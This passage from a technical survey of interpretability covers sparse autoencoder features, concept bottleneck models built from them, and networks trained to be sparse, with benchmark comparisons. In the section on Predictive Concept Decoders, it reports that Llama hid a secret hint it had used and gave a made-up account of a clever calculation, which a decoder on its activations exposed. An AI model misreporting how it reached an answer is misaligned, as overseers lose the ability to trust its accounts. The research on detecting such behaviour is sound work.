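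The quality of the matches varied by concept. For birds with cone-shaped bills, the four photographs that activated the latents most strongly were all correct. For "orange upperparts", three of the four showed birds with orange *under*parts, so the latents matched the colour but not its location. For "sports ball", all four pictures were about tennis, and one had no visible ball. For purple underparts, which are rare in the data, none of the four photographs was correct.

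### The geometry of concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues compare a sparse autoencoder with a trained concept bottleneck instead of with the labels. Neither model gives its concept directions negative weights, so the vectors each model can build from them form a cone. In a plane, for example, directions at 40 and 50 degrees produce a cone 10 degrees wide. If the bottleneck's direction for "red wing" lies inside the autoencoder's cone, adding the autoencoder's features together with suitable weights can produce it. Rocchi and colleagues expect a good dictionary to build human concepts from a few features, though they don't expect every feature to match a human concept.

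Three of their measures are:

- Coverage. For each bottleneck direction, they find the closest vector in the autoencoder's cone, with a penalty for using many features. Coverage is the total squared length of these vectors divided by the total squared length of the bottleneck directions.
- R². They fit a linear map that predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from all the autoencoder's latents. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the map reproduces.
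- Top-k F1. They assign each latent to the concept whose score it correlates with most. For each photograph, they then compare the concepts assigned to the 20 most active latents with the 20 most active concepts in the bottleneck.

These measures were applied to a ResNet-50 image classifier, using a trained TopK autoencoder and one with random weights. The second dataset is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects.

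| Data | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | Top-20 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The random autoencoder has much higher coverage because its directions are more spread out, which makes its cone wider. Suppose a concept lies at 90 degrees in a plane and the trained directions are at 40 and 50 degrees. The concept is 40 degrees outside their cone, so without the penalty its coverage is cos²(40°), or 0.59. Random directions at 10 and 170 degrees have a coverage of 1, because adding them in equal amounts gives a vector at 90 degrees. Yet each is 80 degrees from the concept, twice as far as the nearer trained direction.

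Rocchi and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well the two autoencoders cover each other. On the birds, the random cone covered 0.52 of the trained directions, while the trained cone covered only 0.10 of the random ones. They also proved that a random dictionary can build every concept a trained one can if the trained cone lies entirely inside the random one. A coverage of 0.52 is well short of that, so the proof does not strictly apply, but the asymmetry fits the explanation.

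The high R² and low F1 on the birds are also compatible. For example, a model could have 100 latents and 100 independent concepts, each present half the time. Each latent equals the number of concepts present, plus 0.1 if its own concept is one of them. Adding up all the latents and dividing by 100.1 gives the number of concepts present. Subtracting that number from any latent leaves 0.1 if its concept is present and 0 otherwise. A linear map can therefore recover every concept perfectly, so R² is 1. But each latent's correlation with its own concept is only 0.11, so nobody could name a latent from its values alone.

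The R² of 0.96 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The autoencoder has 4,096 latents and the dataset has only 11,788 photographs, so a linear map may fit the scores closely whatever the latents represent. The random autoencoder reached an R² of 0.85, and even the scores of a bottleneck with random weights could be predicted with an R² of 0.71.

The trained autoencoder's F1 score of 0.09 on the bird data also shows little agreement, because it is within the range expected by chance. The bottleneck has 168 concepts, so two random sets of 20 would share 2.4 on average, for an F1 score of 0.12. If several latents belong to the same concept, so that the 20 most active latents cover only ten concepts, the chance level is 0.08. ImageNet provides better evidence of a match, because with 3,545 concepts the chance level is below 0.01. However, its concept labels came from a vision-language model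 rather than from people.

Enlarging the dictionary also has mixed effects here. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 latents raised coverage on the birds from 0.07 to 0.79 but lowered the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.08.

### Do the features form sensible families?

People also arrange concepts from general to specific. They know that a chicken is a bird and that a racket is part of tennis. Grandien and colleagues turned this into requirements for sparse features. A parent feature should be more general than its children, and the children should resemble one another. Whenever a child is active, its parent should be too, usually at least as strongly. An active parent should often have an active child.

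An ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP's outputs did fairly well on the first two requirements. About a third of its features fit into a hierarchy, mostly with two levels, in which parents tended to be more general than their children and siblings were similar. It did worse on the requirements about activity, because it showed the partial absorption described earlier and parents were rarely active together with any of their children.

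Some families of parent and child features reflect how the encoder was trained rather than what the pictures show. One parent feature in a Matryoshka autoencoder has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. The word "pool" connects these children because the encoder, CLIP, learned from images paired with text. A person would probably name the parent feature "pool", which correctly identifies the shared word, but the feature isn't a single visual concept.

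Grandien and colleagues did not have people judge these hierarchies, but they did check their measures of generality and similarity against ImageNet's existing hierarchy of categories. They measured a feature's generality by how much its images differ in the encoder's representation, using the same kind of similarity score that hardly separated trained from untrained autoencoders in the tests by Klotz and colleagues.

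### When the human list leaves something out

Sometimes a mismatch is a sign that the human concepts are incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean shortens both. Without the concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other.

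A pair of human concepts and a sparse feature are called "frustrated" when the sign of the relation between the two distances differs from the product of the signs of their relations to depth. Here, the two distances are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth, so the product is positive and the signs differ.

How the relation between directions is measured can affect the findings. Rocchi and colleagues compare directions by their geometry alone, which gives equal importance to every part of activation space. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to directions that change a separate classifier's prediction. In simulations of a round and a flat Earth, this weighted measure detected more frustration on the round one (p = 0.005), while ordinary angles between directions did not show a clear difference (p = 0.12).

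On 600 artificial datasets, concept bottlenecks were less accurate, both on the task and on their own concepts, when a hidden concept conflicted with the known ones (called "frustration"). An unrestricted classifier did about equally well whether the concepts conflicted or agreed. Bottlenecks lose accuracy because the hidden concept can cancel the evidence from the known ones. For example, if a hidden concept makes "yes" more likely but tends to occur when the known signs of "yes" are absent, those signs become less useful.

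The evidence from real data is weaker. In one task, a bottleneck distinguished gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape. Adding a third concept, a solid wing pattern, reduced the frustration between the first two. In a model that detects sarcastic headlines, adding emotional intensity reduced the frustration between positive and negative sentiment. Both results have a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold, and come from ten training runs on overlapping data. The researchers also chose the concepts knowing that they conflicted. These experiments did not test whether the measure could help find a concept that nobody has thought of.

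### Are human labels a fair standard?

A feature that matches no label may still represent something real. The high-low frequency detectors that Olah and colleagues found, for example, would match no bird attribute. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that the encoder relies on. A large number of unmatched features is therefore weak evidence against a dictionary.

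The labels also contain mistakes. Among the photographs that most strongly activated the latents for "striped breast", Klotz and colleagues found a bird with visible stripes that was labelled as having none. The bottleneck that Rocchi and colleagues use as a reference has other problems. Its bird labels are majority votes within each species, and their main experiments train it jointly, which makes leakage more likely. An autoencoder could match the bottleneck's concept scores partly because both contain information that the concept names do not cover. When the bottleneck was trained independently, the TopK autoencoder's R² fell from 0.94 to 0.90, but the ranking of autoencoder types changed little.

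These objections are less convincing when someone needs a particular concept. A birder who wants to know whether a model recognises orange upperparts gets little help from a feature for orange anywhere on the bird, even if that feature is real. Faulty labels cannot easily explain the whole gap between autoencoders and linear probes, because the probes did better with the same labels. The comparison may still be partly unfair, because a probe can learn the annotators' habits, such as which shades they call orange, while an autoencoder trained without labels cannot.

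## Concept bottlenecks built from sparse features

The scores in a concept bottleneck must predict the output well and be ones that people can name, but they don't have to match an existing list of concepts. Several groups have therefore built bottlenecks from sparse features that they found in a trained network, even though such features rarely match people's concepts one to one. They usually left the naming to another AI model.

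Earlier attempts to avoid human labels worked in the opposite order, starting with a list of concepts. In a label-free concept bottleneck, a language model lists concepts for each class, and a model trained on captioned images then scores every photograph for them. Some listed concepts are useless because a photograph can't show them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a list for classifying skin lesions included "warm to the touch". Other concepts are visible, but the network may not represent them. Starting from the network's own features avoids this second problem.

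### Using the features directly

The simplest hybrid is DN-CBM, which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Discover-then-Name*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of CLIP's image encoder for about three million web images. They then name the features with CLIP's text encoder, which represents words in the same space as images, so that the word "dog" lies close to pictures of dogs. From a list of 20,000 common English words, they give each feature the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's dictionary direction. Finally, they train a linear classifier on the feature activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Only the classifier has to be retrained for a new task.

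The method always returns a name, even if the closest word is a poor fit. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two features for bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave better names. Participants in a user study found the features more consistent and better named than CLIP's individual neurons. The features furthest from their assigned word often had no clear meaning.

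DN-CBM loses little accuracy when there is no limit on the number of concepts it can use. On ImageNet, *Discover-then-Name* reports 79.5%, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier that uses CLIP's outputs directly.

The concept names were also good enough to guide a useful intervention. In one dataset, the training photographs always show land birds on land and water birds on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. DN-CBM correctly classified 57.5% of the test photographs of water birds on land. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised this to 71.3%, and removing those concepts instead lowered it to 28.8%.

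### Rebuilding an image from named concepts

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses sparse features only to find candidate concept names. A vision-language model describes the images that activate each feature most. A language model turns the descriptions into concepts and filters out any that are not visible or only describe the background. The method then approximates CLIP's vector for an image as a weighted sum of the text vectors of a few concepts, discards the remainder, and classifies the image from the sum. The weights serve as the concept scores.

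Across 11 datasets, this method averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's outputs. With a smaller version of CLIP, it identified 72.0% of the birds, while a bottleneck trained on human attribute labels identified 65.1%.

The scores are harder to interpret than the concept names suggest, because one concept can replace another in a sparse sum, much as in absorption. If "yellow petals" accounts for most of an image's vector, "yellow" may get no weight even though the flower is yellow. Some explanations are also odd. One of the top concepts for a photograph that the model correctly classified as a Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

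### Keeping only the concepts that matter for one image

A penalty on the classifier's weights limits how many concepts each class uses, but different classes use different concepts, so the scores for one image can still depend on many of them. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2025) reports that in a label-free bottleneck for ImageNet, an average of 4,238 concepts per image affected at least one class score, which is too many for anyone to read.

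Their alternative, the unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM), finds directions with nonnegative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. This older method also represents activations as weighted sums of shared directions, with no negative weights. The UCBM measures the cosine similarity between an image's activations and each direction, subtracts a learned offset for each concept, and keeps the k highest results. Suppose three concepts have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second has an offset of 0.2 while the others have none. The results are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so with k = 2 the model keeps the first and third.

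On ImageNet, the UCBM used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image and was 79.3% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original network. On the birds, it was 75.0% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the original network, but about a third of its concepts were still active on each photograph.

UCBM concepts have no names, so users work out what each one means from the image crops that best match its direction. The researchers tried naming the concepts with GPT-4o, but had to correct or rewrite many poor descriptions by hand, especially for abstract concepts.

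### Counting the concepts behind a decision

The accuracy of concept bottlenecks is hard to compare when one model uses 40 concepts per decision and another uses 4,000. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer.

NEC can be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. But a class may need many concepts to cover its variety, even if each image needs only a few. For example, ImageNet's pineapple class includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field.

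De Santis and colleagues therefore count contributions to individual decisions. The contribution of concept k to a class is

uₖ = |score of concept k × weight of concept k for that class|.

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, averaged over all images and classes. Suppose that five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 to the score for "crow", for a total of 10. The three largest add up to 9, which is below the target of 9.5, and the fourth raises the sum to 9.6, so four concepts are enough for this decision. All five have nonzero weights and would count towards NEC. If the target were 100%, NCC would equal NEC, provided that no concept score is exactly zero.

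NCC averages over all classes, including those that are implausible for a given image, so it may understate how many concepts the predicted class needs. De Santis and colleagues note that one can also calculate NCC for the predicted class alone.

### Treating a name as a hypothesis

DN-CBM assumes that the nearest word is what a feature means. De Santis and colleagues consider a name only a hypothesis, and one that is often difficult to check. Their mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM) therefore uses sparse features to discover concepts, but not to measure them. For the birds, it works as follows:

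1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an existing species classifier and delete latents that are rarely active, provided that this barely affects the classifier's performance.
2. For each remaining feature, GPT-4.1 sees ten photographs that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It writes a short description without using the name of a species. The researchers then merge features whose descriptions are nearly identical.
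3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 photographs per concept as showing the concept or not. Half of them activate the feature, unless too few photographs do.
4. The researchers set the sparse autoencoder aside and train a new concept layer on these labels. The new layer reads the original classifier's activations, which stay fixed. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the species from the new concept scores.

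This produced 278 concepts for the birds and 2,648 for ImageNet. Labelling cost about 14 cents per concept, or roughly $39 for the birds.

The labels are cheap but not very accurate. In a check on bird attributes that already had human labels, GPT-4.1 agreed with those labels 69.5% of the time. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised agreement to 74.0% but required 25 times as many requests. The human labels are also noisy, so these figures probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy.

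### Accuracy with about five concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared several bottlenecks at an NCC of 5.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | too expensive to run |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, better of two encoders | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

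M-CBM comes within three to seven percentage points of the original classifier and clearly outperforms the other methods. DN-CBM does much worse here than in its own evaluation, where it reached 79.5% on ImageNet with the same type of encoder and no such limit. That accuracy evidently depended on combining many concepts.

M-CBM correctly identified a great grey shrike in a photograph, mainly from the concepts "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". For the same photograph, DN-CBM wrongly predicted a scissor-tailed flycatcher, based on "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

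The comparison is not entirely fair to DN-CBM, because it can only use CLIP, while M-CBM started from a network already trained to identify these bird species. The gap on the birds therefore reflects the choice of both network and concepts. The comparison also leaves out UCBM.

### Can meaningless concepts do as well?

Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a bottleneck can be about as accurate with random words as with sensible concepts. This is possible because a wide concept layer can pass on the network's activations whatever its concepts are called. Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 1. The score for "pizza" happens to be the first activation plus twice the second, which is 5. The score for "violin" is the first minus the second, which is 2. A linear classifier can recover both activations:

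(pizza + 2 × violin)/3 = 3 and (pizza − violin)/3 = 1.

It can therefore do anything a linear classifier could do with the original activations. More generally, *VLG-CBM* shows that a final layer with no limit on its weights can match the original network's accuracy when there are about as many random concepts as activations. Other studies found that half as many can be enough. M-CBM computes 278 bird concepts from 512 activations, which is more than half, so the number of concepts alone would not prevent this.

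Limiting the number of concepts per decision helps, because recovering the activations usually takes many concepts at once. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by replacing the UCBM's directions with random ones. As they reduced the number of active concepts, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high with the discovered ones.

Such a limit does not help if the concept labels depend on the classes. In the original VLG-CBM, a language model proposes concepts for each species, and an object detector checks for each concept only in photographs of the species it was proposed for. Suppose one of the crow's concepts is "bird pizza". The detector may apply this label by mistake, but only to photographs of crows, so a layer trained on the labels learns to detect crows under the name "bird pizza". De Santis and colleagues used such random phrases and got close to the original classifier's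 accuracy with an NCC of only about 1.5.

They therefore modified VLG-CBM for their comparison by labelling every concept on all the photographs, which lowered its accuracy with both real and random concepts. M-CBM's real concepts gave higher accuracy than random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but similar accuracy from about 10. Even at low NCC, accuracy with random phrases was far above chance.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related test that keeps the real concept names but shuffles the labels among the training images. A label-free bottleneck remained almost as accurate as with the correct labels, while one with yes-or-no concept scores fell to about chance, as it should, since shuffled labels contain no information about individual images.

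High accuracy therefore shows that the concept layer contains information about the classes, but it is weak evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. The accuracy gap between real and meaningless concepts at the same NCC is better evidence. By that measure, M-CBM's concepts have an advantage over meaningless ones when each decision uses only a few concepts, but not when it can use more.

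When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1, which names and labels the concepts, with an open model, M-CBM's average AUC for predicting its own concept labels on birds fell from 90% to 74%. But its accuracy in classifying the species fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. They suggest that leakage may explain the small drop on birds, because separating 200 species may take less information than separating 1,000 varied classes.

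How much a method leaks also depends on the data. Debole and colleagues found that VLG-CBM was the only method that largely avoided leakage on one dataset, but on the celebrity photographs its leakage score was 92%, compared with 41% for an ordinary concept bottleneck.

### Adding the concepts that users want

A bottleneck made only from discovered features may not contain the concept a user cares about. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by training a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. The latents far outnumbered the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, but they lacked 27% of the concepts in one list and 45% in the other.

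Each latent also received two scores. The interpretability score measures how well the latent's activity matches the best-fitting name from a list of about 1,200 concepts. The steerability score comes from a test with LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA is given a blank white image, with the latent set to a high value, and is asked what the image shows. The score is the similarity between its one-word answer and the latent's name. For example, setting a latent named "dishwasher" to a high value produced the answer "dishwasher", but doing the same with one named "file cabinet" produced "fax".

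Of the latents, 38.7% were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability, but only 18.8% were above average on both. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would have been. A latent that matches its name well is therefore only slightly more likely than others to steer the model towards that name.

The hybrid, CB-SAE, deletes the latents with the lowest combined scores and keeps 30,000. It then adds new latents for any concepts on the user's list that the remaining ones don't cover. Training the new latents has three aims: to restore the reconstruction quality lost by the deletions, to match CLIP's scores for the named concepts, and to keep the new latents readable from the reconstructed activations. The third aim is meant to ensure that changing a concept's latent changes the activations in the right way.

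With LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and steerability from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of the gain came from deleting latents, as the 30,000 that remained already averaged 0.238 for interpretability and 0.263 for steerability. Some improvement was inevitable because the researchers had chosen these latents using similar scores. The main benefit of the new latents is that users can choose their concepts. They were also easier to interpret (0.323) than the ones they joined, but slightly less steerable (0.231).

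*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines chosen concepts with free features. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model marks where it is. One part of the autoencoder learns to predict both, and a second part learns free features that reconstruct whatever the concepts miss. Using location as well as presence helps separate the concepts from the background. In one layer, the part of the reconstruction from facial concepts had a 47% larger error on the background than on the face, while the two errors were almost equal for a method that did not use locations.

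Researchers can change a concept score, rebuild the activations and put them back into the original network. One network had misclassified some photographs of male celebrities as female, and these photographs had low scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple". Raising these scores corrected many of the errors. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the automatic labels could lead to a wrong interpretation of the network. The method works better for concepts with a clear location than for abstract ones.

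### A bottleneck that answers questions

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) uses a bottleneck to explain a language model's behaviour. An encoder reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps 16 of 32,768 possible concepts at each token. A decoder, which is an adapted copy of the same language model, receives only these concepts and a question about the model, such as whether it is using a shortcut. The researchers train both parts to predict upcoming text, then train the decoder to answer questions. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for answering many different questions.

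The decoder can reveal information that the model's own answers omit. Huang and colleagues gave Llama a secret hint containing the answer to a mathematics question. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually gave a made-up account of a clever calculation, while the decoder often mentioned the hint. The decoder was best at revealing the hint with the bottleneck removed, so the sparse concepts had left out some of the relevant information.

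Users can check an answer against the active concepts, but the descriptions of those concepts may be too vague to show whether the answer is correct. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But that description also included full stops, which appear in most requests of any kind.

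The evidence is better for one kind of arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and date-related concepts were active in more than 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

### How faithful are the hybrids?

The table applies the three senses of faithfulness to each hybrid. The last column concerns whether the original network uses the concepts as variables in its computation.

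| Hybrid | To the output | To the name | To the original computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | Exact | Depends on the nearest available word | Features come from CLIP, but the classifier is new |
| Sum of named concepts | Exact | Each score depends on which other concepts are in the sum | Approximates CLIP's output, but the classifier is new |
| UCBM | Exact | No names, so users must interpret the images | Directions come from the network, but the classifier is new |
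| M-CBM | Exact | Learned from imperfect AI labels | Both the concept scores and the classifier are new |
| CB-SAE | Approximate | Depends on CLIP's judgement | Interventions have weak effects on average |
| Concept-SAE | Approximate | Learned from AI labels for presence and location | Interventions can correct the network's errors |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Low, because a language model turns the concepts into an answer | Depends on automatic descriptions | Concepts predict behaviour but may not cause it |

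The explanation is exact only if the user sees every concept with a nonzero contribution. An explanation that lists only the concepts needed to reach 95% can point to the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the crow's full score is 10, but the four concepts shown add up to 9.6 if all the contributions are positive. If the raven's score is 9.8 and the user sees all of it, the explanation seems to favour the raven, although the model predicts a crow.

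M-CBM gives up the most in the last column. A sparse feature is tied to the original network because its direction helps reconstruct the activations. M-CBM's new concept layer only has to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, so it can use anything in the activations that correlates with the concept. For example, a score for "black mask across eyes" could rely partly on grey plumage, because shrikes usually have both. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a concept layer has learned the intended concept or a spurious correlation.

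The final classifier weakens the link to the original network further, because it is trained on the correct species rather than the network's predictions, so training doesn't reward it for copying the network's mistakes. De Santis and colleagues ask whether such models can serve as interpretable approximations of the original, but similar accuracy cannot show this. Two classifiers with accuracies of 76.7% and 73.7% could disagree on as few as 3% of the photographs or as many as half. These two probably agree much more often than the worst case, since both use the same activations, but one would have to compare their individual predictions to find out.

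This matters to someone who wants to know why the existing classifier confuses crows with ravens, but hardly matters to someone who intends to use M-CBM instead, because the explanation then only has to describe M-CBM. DN-CBM and the UCBM keep a closer link to the network's activations, but they also replace the part that makes the decision. Only CB-SAE and Concept-SAE put changed activations back into an existing model and observe what it does.

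Even then, a successful intervention can be ambiguous. Concept-SAE uses a small trained network to convert concept scores into activations, and this network may have learned to include features that usually accompany a beard in the training photographs, such as a broader jaw. Raising the "beard" score could then correct a prediction because the activations also encode a broader jaw, even if the original network ignores beards.

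## Networks trained to be sparse or disentangled from the start

The hybrids in the previous section add a concept layer to an existing network, which leaves open whether the network uses those concepts. Researchers can avoid this question by building a network whose computation has to pass through the units that people will interpret, so no separate dictionary is needed to approximate the activations. Such networks are usually less accurate or need more computing power, and someone still has to find out what each unit means.

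### A linear model with changing weights

A linear model is easy to explain because each input contributes its value times a fixed weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept this form but let neural networks compute both parts:

y = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x).

Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is its relevance for that input. If a handwritten digit scores 0.9 on a "diagonal stroke" concept whose relevance to "7" is 2, the concept adds 1.8 to the score for "7".

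This form explains nothing by itself. A network could set h₁(x) to 1 for every image and let θ₁(x) do all the work, and the explanation would always be that concept 1 mattered. Training therefore includes a stability penalty,

‖∇ₓy − θ(x)ᵀ∇ₓh(x)‖,

which compares how the output changes when the input changes slightly with how it would change if the relevances stayed fixed. In the degenerate case h₁ never changes, so the penalty applies to every change in the output.

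The network learns its concepts without labels, and people name them afterwards, as they do with sparse features. An autoencoder loss makes the concepts retain enough information to rebuild the input, and a sparsity constraint encourages the network to describe each input with few, non-overlapping concepts. On handwritten digits, the model was 99.1% accurate without the stability penalty and 98.7% accurate with the strongest one tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was 78.6% accurate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of that size. The concepts it learned from the photographs were mostly dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes.

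*GlanceNets* argues that sparsity alone cannot stop a concept from capturing something that means nothing to a person, and that the theorem of Locatello and colleagues makes alignment impossible without supervision. The second objection goes too far, because sparsity can identify the right latents under suitable conditions. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not show that their method meets any such condition, so the first objection stands. The relevances are also opaque. They come from a more complex network than the concepts do, and nothing explains why a stroke has a relevance of 2 in one image and 0.5 in another.

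Concept whitening uses examples of known concepts instead. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations, with a module that also removes the correlations between them, then rotates the axes towards the known concepts. The freedom to rotate the axes defeats unsupervised disentanglement, but it is useful here because the examples determine the rotation. Chen, Bei and Rudin report no loss of accuracy. But as with independent latents, concepts that usually occur together cannot each match an axis exactly.

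### Replacing activations with codes

A concept score can leak information through its exact value, as the crow's 0.9 and the blackbird's 0.7 did. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) remove the exact values. At each chosen point in a language model, they compare the activation vector with thousands of learned vectors, called codes, and replace it with the sum of the k most similar ones, so each code is either in the sum or not. They fine-tune a pretrained model together with the codes so that the model learns to work with these sums.

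The first test used number sequences from an artificial system with 100 known states, which the network had to track. Although each feed-forward layer (the part of a language model that contains its neurons) output only 128 numbers, individual codes stood for individual states. When a code indicated a state, it was right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron when both detected the same share of that state's occurrences. Swapping one state's codes for another's shifted the predictions almost entirely to the other state. However, this network used only one code per codebook, and only 63.7% of the moves it generated between states were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original network. Using 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.8%.

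On ordinary text, using codes reduced accuracy moderately. A model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly. With eight codes per attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), it predicted 46.7% correctly, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mention football from 7.5% to 95%. Some codes are harder to name. One code for fighting, in a smaller model trained on children's stories, was active on the word "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel".

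### Few active neurons, few active experts

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies the TopK rule of sparse autoencoders to the model's own neurons. Its five-layer model, also trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps only the eight most active for each token. In a detection test like the one for sparse features, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of these neurons were 86.6% accurate. Its descriptions of neurons in ordinary models were 60.5% accurate for a model that predicts text equally well and 66.7% accurate for one of the same width.

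The cost is width, since the ordinary model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons. Across 35 models, the loss was close to

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 (the size of the residual stream) and K is the number that stay active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Children's stories are very simple text, so the formula may not hold for larger models.

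This model also shows how much a separate dictionary can miss. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, with the correct total number of latents and the correct number of active ones. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest learned direction was only 0.465. For a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, the average was 0.709.

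To save computation, many large language models already use only part of the network for each token. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for 58 concepts in 12 models, using classifiers that could read between one and 64 neurons. A single neuron was often enough in the experts, while dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, usually needed more. The experts' advantage grew as the router selected a smaller share of them. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which used the best expert in any layer for each concept and so had many candidates to choose from. It also tested each chosen expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it.

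Even if the neurons inside each expert are easy to interpret, the layer mixes the experts' outputs by adding them together. If two experts output (2, 1) and (−1, 3), the layer passes on (1, 4), and neither number comes from a single expert. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), the router selects 38 of 768 experts for each token, and each selected expert writes one number to a coordinate that no other expert in that layer can change.

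A specificity score, (r − q)/(1 − q), measures how readable the coordinates are. Here r is how well a coordinate's description fits new passages that activate the coordinate, and q is how well another coordinate's description fits the same passages. If r = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
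| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture has the least readable coordinates. This is compatible with what Herbst, Wermter and Lee found, because they examined neurons inside the experts, not the experts' summed outputs. All three models do a similar amount of computation per token. Compared with the dense model, separate coordinates have no drawback except the extra parameters to store, but they lose most of the improvement in loss that experts normally bring. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs scored 0.489, so the built-in coordinates were about as readable as a separate dictionary. The scores come from one trained model of each type, and later layers can still mix the coordinates.

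*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) takes a different approach and makes the neurons inside the experts sparse as well.

### Removing most of the connections

A unit that is rarely active can still have thousands of connections, which makes it hard to follow what it does. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They started with a dense network, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

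They then looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that perform one task. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

One circuit closes a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. It needs only 12 units and nine connections. One neuron is positive for both types of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

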